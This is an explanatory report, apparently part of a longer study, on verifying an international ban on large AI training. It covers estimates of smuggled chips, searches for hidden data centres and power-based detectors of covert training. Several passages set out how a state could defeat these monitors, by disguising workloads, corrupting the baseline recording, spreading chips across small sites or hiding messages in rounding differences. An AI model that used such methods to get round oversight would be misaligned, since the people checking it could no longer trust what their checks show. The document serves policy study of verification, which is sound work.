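Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's.

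One of the largest cases in the estimate is a chip balance for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

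In another case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly traced only $510 million of that to China. The allegations in these two cases and ten smaller ones add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not tested most of them.

To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It used a central value of about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. This guess affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 1.5 million at 10%.

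Epoch also estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers in smuggled chips in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both.

Other estimates also agree more closely than independent ones would. The think tank CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that estimates of China's compute vary so much that the United States should require cloud companies to know their customers. ChinaTalk derived its smuggling figure from CNAS's, and Epoch took part of its method from CNAS, so all three could share a mistake.

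Public documents reveal very little of this trade. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identifies at least 56 restricted chips in six months of contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes. Buyers often ordered the chips with many other products, which made them harder to notice. In September, C4ADS (2026) described 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that had reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At about $30,000 a chip, the contracts and shipments together cover some 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's estimate.

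Visits have not always helped either. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites a press investigation that found that smugglers had disguised other servers as the ones inspectors were coming to see.

An agreement that included China would remove some of these problems. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so many of them are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could count them. But a government that wanted to cheat could do more than a smuggler. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) reports that China's spy agency is running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. The 3% is therefore better evidence of how incomplete the sales records would be when an agreement began than of how many chips would stay hidden after inspections started.

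### Looking for the buildings

Chips use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. Ten thousand of them at one site would need about 14 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized factory. A project with 1.5 million would need about 2.1 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do the same work with less power, so a secret project in 2029 would be easier to hide than these figures suggest.

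Satellites could detect a large project's construction work, power lines and cooling equipment, and perhaps its heat. Inspectors could look for sites that use more electricity than their declared activity explains, and for purchases of transformers, cooling units and network equipment. A state could defeat some of these checks by putting the computers where heavy power use looks normal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China builds its secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam.

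In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the search for hidden sites from checks on what declared computers are doing. They want states to be able to rule out both secret data centres and large, scattered collections of chips, focusing on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They rate satellite images and public information as useful supplements, but less robust than their six main methods. Three of those methods depend on people and could start soon: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They concede that nobody knows how well these three would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

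Searching for buildings and counting chips are both least effective against small projects, but for different reasons. Ten thousand chips could fall within the margin of error of the sales records, and a 14-megawatt building could pass for a factory. If inspectors used both methods, a state would have to evade both to keep its project hidden.

### How many chips might escape

A member of MIRI's governance team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement. He prefaced the figure with "Nobody knows". A state might hide chips before the agreement began, or collect large numbers of gaming chips and adapt them, though he thought inspectors would easily notice the second method. He expected the hidden stock to shrink as chips wore out.

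The AI Futures Project made a more detailed estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. *Plan A* gives an 80% probability that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten uses a figure near the pessimistic end, with 1.5% of chips missed.

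Because of the word "unambiguous", American officials might have plenty of suspicions and still count as having missed the diversion. Iraq's neighbours and enemies had suspicions for years, and some of those suspicions were wrong.

The one-year head start may also be too short, since negotiations could easily last longer and a government might begin hiding chips as soon as it expected a deal. But chips hidden early would soon be a small share of the world's total. *Plan A* assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, about nine times as many as Epoch's figures imply for the end of 2025. At that rate the stock roughly doubles every year, so a hidden stockpile that was 1% of the total three years before a deal would be about 0.1% when the deal began.

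### What a 1% error could train

A percentage that looks small can still be a lot of computing power. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Training runs never reach the peak, so suppose that the chip averages 40% of it, or 4 × 10^14. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations then needs:

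10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A training run that takes 10,000 chips about 290 days could take 2 million chips about 35 hours. Inspectors would miss that many chips if they missed 1% of 200 million H100-equivalents.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Basis | Share of 200 million | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of the guess from MIRI | 0.005% | 290 days |
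| 200,000 | Low end of *Plan A*'s range | 0.1% | 14 days |
| 500,000 | High end of the guess from MIRI | 0.25% | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | *Plan A*'s median | 0.75% | 2 days |
| 2 million | A 1% error | 1% | 35 hours |
| 2.8 million | High end of *Plan A*'s range | 1.4% | 25 hours |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because a state that scattered its chips to hide them would struggle to use them all efficiently on one run. Even so, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8,000 of the 200 million chips, or all but one in 25,000, to stop anyone from secretly completing such a run within a year. In their best result, inspectors in Iraq accounted for all but two of 819 missiles. The same success rate with chips would leave nearly 500,000 unaccounted for.

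A chip balance therefore cannot enforce a limit of 10^26 operations by itself once the world has this many chips, but it can limit the size of a secret project.

### Why a secret project might be slow

The AI Futures Project accepts that a secret project could train a large model but doubts that it could get far ahead by doing so. Researchers improve AI by testing many ideas, most of which fail, and these tests need compute beyond what the final training run uses. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be available for AI research and development, so a secret project with 1.5 million would have about 1.5% as much compute as everyone else.

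The authors' best guess is that ten times less compute makes the last stretch towards superintelligence, when AI does most of the research, six times slower. They give an 80% probability that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. If the same factor f applies to each further tenfold cut, a project with R times less compute is slower by:

f^(log₁₀ R)

| Secret project's H100-equivalents | Slower by, if f = 3.5 | If f = 6 | If f = 8 |
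|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (R = 200) | 18 times | 62 times | 120 times |
| 1.5 million (R = 67) | 10 times | 26 times | 44 times |

If the world's open projects, without any restrictions, could cover that stretch in one year, a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need between 10 and 44 years. This fits Astral Codex Ten's report that the authors expect a secret project to need more than a decade.

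A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. The six weapons programmes and sites that outsiders exposed took a median of seven years to become public. If secret AI projects had the same median and an equal chance of exposure every year, a 290-day project would have a 92% chance of staying secret until it finished, and a 26-year project would have an 8% chance. The real chances may be higher, because the median leaves out programmes that nobody found, or lower, because a two-gigawatt data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory.

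In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. It concludes that the risk of trying "would not be worth taking in the first place".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the odds alone. If a government thought winning was worth more than nine times what it would lose by failing, a 10% chance would be enough to tempt it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised another objection, that China might gain by slowing the United States down while it cheated. This would be a good reason to cheat if getting caught had only minor consequences. But if the deal collapsed when the cheating was discovered, China would be back in a race that, in the scenario, it had been losing.

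The estimate of the slowdown is also uncertain. The authors say that most of their uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, and the calculation extends their factor across nearly two tenfold cuts. Researchers have developed many recent improvements with the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer, although some improvements only show their benefit in much larger runs. The secret project would also not have to invent everything itself, because *Plan A* would make AI research public and, as one of the plan's defenders points out, "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

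### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips 290 days to train this year could be trained in the same time with about 3,300 chips next year, about 120 four years from now, and one chip nine years from now. Inspectors could count chips as accurately as ever and still learn less each year about who could train a dangerous model.

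A fixed limit on operations also goes out of date. At the same rate, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, so a limit of 10^26 would forbid it now and allow it a year later. A limit of 10^25 would be stricter but harder to enforce, because a cheat would need only 1,000 hidden chips to reach it in 290 days.

*Plan A* proposes restricting research on better algorithms while letting the legal projects keep adding chips, so that any hidden stock matters less and less. Tom Davidson, whose criticism *Plan A* discusses, objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, their owners could quickly use them for the research it had restricted. Governments could instead limit the total number of chips, which *Plan A* considers easier to enforce. But if legal research had only a million H100-equivalents, a secret project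 with 1.5 million would be the largest research project on Earth.

Training spread over many sites poses a different problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. As distributed training methods improve, the sites could become even smaller. If a state put 100 chips in each of 100 buildings, each building would need only about 140 kilowatts, about as much as a supermarket might use.

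Spreading the chips out creates a risk for the state, because inspectors can expose the project by finding any one of the sites. If the 100 buildings were among 500,000 that used a similar amount of power, and inspectors visited 5,000 at random, they would have a 63% chance of entering at least one of the 100. But 5,000 visits would probably be enough to search every site in the country big enough to hold all 10,000 chips. The state would also need people to install and repair computers at 100 sites, and any of those workers might reveal the project.

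## Secret AI training: checking declared computers, researchers and whole countries

A company can use a chip for forbidden training even after inspectors have counted it. Iraq did something similar before 1991, when it secretly made a tiny amount of plutonium in a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban large-scale training but allow inference (running a finished model). The same chips do both, so inspectors would have to detect when a company was training a new model in a data centre it claimed to be using to answer customers' questions. They would have to do this without copying the company's models or reading its customers' messages.

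*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed systems for enforcing AI agreements and finds that they focus more on checking declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Checking declared chips is also easier, because inspectors know where they are. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut and check that it stays off.

### Re-running a sample of the work

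Inspectors could compare a company's records with what its computers actually sent and received. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash, or short code, from all the data that passed. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash alone. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data.

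Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes at random, and the company would have to provide the matching data. A separate set of computers would then repeat the calculation to check that the declared model produced the recorded answer to the recorded question.

If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks will catch at least one false record with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 0.1% of a data centre's records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of catching at least one, whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion. If one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%.

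Like random visits to listed sites, this check covers only what is on the list. A company could train a model inside the building without sending anything through the cable, then carry it out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues say their device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and they assume somebody else is guarding the building.

Rounding makes the re-run harder. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. A company whose results did not match could blame rounding, and it could also hide messages in the small differences.

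Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that when these conditions were the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors may not need the same chips as the company. If companies logged how many requests they processed together, they could no longer blame rounding for mismatched results.

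These tests covered inference. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would re-run declared training in a similar way.

The computers that do this replay need the company's model and often its customers' messages. Inspectors who owned these computers could steal the model and messages, while a company that owned them could fake the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that releases only the result of each check.

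### Watching the power supply

Inspectors also need to know whether the chips did more work than the records explain, and electricity use can help them find out. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference doesn't have this steady rhythm. Training also moves more data between chips than inference does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using both power and network measurements has identified training with 95% accuracy.

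Nvidia's chips already report their temperature, power and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to recognise training on nine types of chip with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised work that was hardest to recognise. Inspectors would learn nothing about the model or its data from the readings, but the chips' owner controls the software that reports them. Inspectors could therefore rely on the readings only if the chips had extra protection against tampering.

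A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on a chip's power supply and could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing its declared work and set a detector to flag anything different, without teaching it what training looks like. The detector caught all 188 hidden training sessions, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

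One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and Kimpson tested only one chip. But at the observed rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, which should happen during a large training run.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. A dishonest host could have spoiled the background measurement at Menzingen similarly. Inspectors can run a training job to check that the detector flags it, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every corrupted recording.

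A single meter for a whole site would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter, which detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked against it, and even then the meter caught at least 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required about two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. A state might still accept that, but it would lose much of the benefit of using declared chips.

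| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing network traffic | Whether the records match what crossed the cables | Very little until inspectors ask for the data | Published design |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared model gave the recorded answer | Models and messages, if the replay computers leak | Exact replay of inference tested on real chips |
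| The chip's own readings | Whether the work resembles training | How busy the chips are | Tested on nine types of chip, without protection against tampering |
| Probe on a chip's power supply | Whether the work resembles training or differs from what the company declared | The timing and intensity of the work | Tested on real hardware, but not across a data centre |
| Meter for a whole site | Whether a large training run is under way | The site's pattern of power use | Simulated |

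In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that states probably could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also expected that states could evade the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments are a good start, but they tested the parts separately, and a working system would need most of them together.

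### Research on eight chips

Even if inspectors caught every large training run, researchers could keep finding ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two advanced models whose developers published detailed accounts of their training. Researchers had developed about half of them on hardware equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s and their cooling need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home electric car charger can draw. Scher (2026) cites this finding in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

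The finding may understate how much computing power research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The hardware researchers used was also roughly doubling every year, and if that trend continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with few chips would have a strong reason to use them more efficiently.

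Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting restrictions on research. Many rely on people. For example, an agreement could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody reports it that year is 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. But 1% may be far too optimistic in a police state. At that rate, 20,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme would have given the West 200 reports a year, yet Biopreparat had existed for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

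Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but not from their own government if it was running the secret project. In Iraq, all 28 people UNMOVIC initially asked for private interviews refused.

Full-time auditors could watch for forbidden research at companies that have declared their work. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. AI systems could also screen the companies' code and show human inspectors only the suspicious parts, but the inspectors would need to be able to confirm that the screening always took place and that nobody had fooled the AI. Neither measure would find an undeclared laboratory.

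A secret laboratory that discovers a better training method on eight chips may eventually need more chips than it has, and will probably want to use the method on a large declared cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on such clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. This could stop the laboratory from using its discovery on declared chips, but not on hidden ones.

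### When AI systems do the research

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the most capable AI. Inspectors could track a group that size and notice if fifty of its members stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

AI companies are already automating parts of their research. Once AI systems can do nearly all of it, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts. If the systems let 10 people do the work of 100, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the yearly chance that somebody reports it falls from 63% to 10%. Inspectors would also have fewer people to interview.

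Hidden chips would also become more useful, because they could run AI systems that do research as well as those systems' experiments. On declared chips, software could scan what AI systems read and write for forbidden research, or the chips could run only approved models. Scher notes that intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But neither method works on chips that inspectors have not found, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions.

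A government could also steal a capable model instead of training one, and Scher doubts that AI companies could keep out a well-resourced state.

### Judging a whole country

Inspectors would have to combine all this information to decide whether a country was secretly training AI. The IAEA does something similar for nuclear material before it draws its broader conclusion. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether the IAEA's methods could work for AI.

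Like the IAEA, an AI agency could compare a country's reports with the agency's own findings and with outside sources. Suppose a country declares no large training runs, but satellite images show new power lines to an old factory, and several chip engineers have taken jobs nearby with a company that sells nothing. The factory may have an innocent use, such as making batteries, but the agency would have good reason to ask to visit.

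Krawec considered AI equivalents for 24 IAEA tools. A public database of news, research papers and chip shipments was among the most feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports from AI companies came next. Mandatory lists of the hardware in every data centre were much less feasible, since no international body has the power to demand them. But the first two are also the easiest for a government with a secret project to evade, because it can keep the project out of the news and out of voluntary reports.

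An AI agency would also have to decide what amount of secret training matters, and revise that amount as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

### What 33 treaties suggest

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses a database of 33 arms control treaties and 99 verification mechanisms, compiled at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Under two-country treaties, the parties nearly always inspected each other. For example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. The paper therefore recommends a new inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members.

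The group also identifies three ways in which AI differs from the weapons in earlier treaties:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian purpose, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than testing for a chemical.
- **Staff pay.** IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
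- **Speed of change.** The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

Biological inspectors have already dealt with equipment that could make either vaccines or anthrax, so dual use is less new than the comparison with sarin suggests. That precedent is not encouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. The pay gap may be easier to solve, because governments could pay more. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but it could raise the same suspicions that UNSCOM faced when it borrowed experts from governments.

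The new inspectorate would continuously monitor data such as power use and chip exports, and unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection. No state would have to accuse another, as it must to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. False alarms would sometimes trigger inspections too, but this could be an advantage, because an inspection would no longer look like an accusation if innocent countries were inspected regularly.

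### Warning instead of limits

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

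Daley considers a less ambitious deal between the United States and China, in which both could keep training AI but would have to declare large runs in advance and allow monitoring. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs. But a state gains less by hiding a run it could legally do openly, so inspectors could deter it with a lower chance of detection. In Avenhaus's model, the chance they need falls from 80% to 50% if the gain from hiding a run falls from four times the penalty for being caught to the same size as the penalty.

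The deal would appeal most to countries that expect any lead in AI to be temporary. A country that expects a lead to give it lasting dominance has good reason to keep its progress secret. The warning about a training run would also have to come before anyone has copied the finished model.

Inspections can expose secrets as well as violations, and Daley argues that better AI could make this problem worse. Software that uses power data to detect secret training might also reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. A government that fears this will share less data, which leaves the other side less certain and inclined to ask for more. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country check what inspectors have collected and kept, but is unsure whether such systems would work against a determined state.

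### Officials can explain alarms away

One objection to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is that officials still have to interpret the evidence its instruments produce. An official who helped negotiate an agreement may prefer to believe that an odd power reading came from a faulty meter, while someone who opposed the agreement may see it as proof of cheating.

Governments have made both kinds of error before. Western leaders took years to confront Moscow over its real biological weapons programme, and American analysts explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's false story about mobile laboratories in Iraq.

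In Daley's example, the two countries agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and how to respond to one. That would make it harder to ignore an alarm, though officials could still argue about whether a particular reading met the definition. Automatic inspections would help more, because they would produce further evidence before anyone had to decide whether a country was cheating.

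### What governments and companies have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how this will work.

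A channel for incidents could help the two governments clear up a false alarm, but it does not let either inspect the other's data centres.

AI companies regularly publish "system cards", which describe the abilities and risks of their models, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. These can tell outsiders more about the models that companies disclose, but they are little help in finding secret ones. As of December 2026, no international treaty limits AI training, and no international inspectorate looks for secret training.
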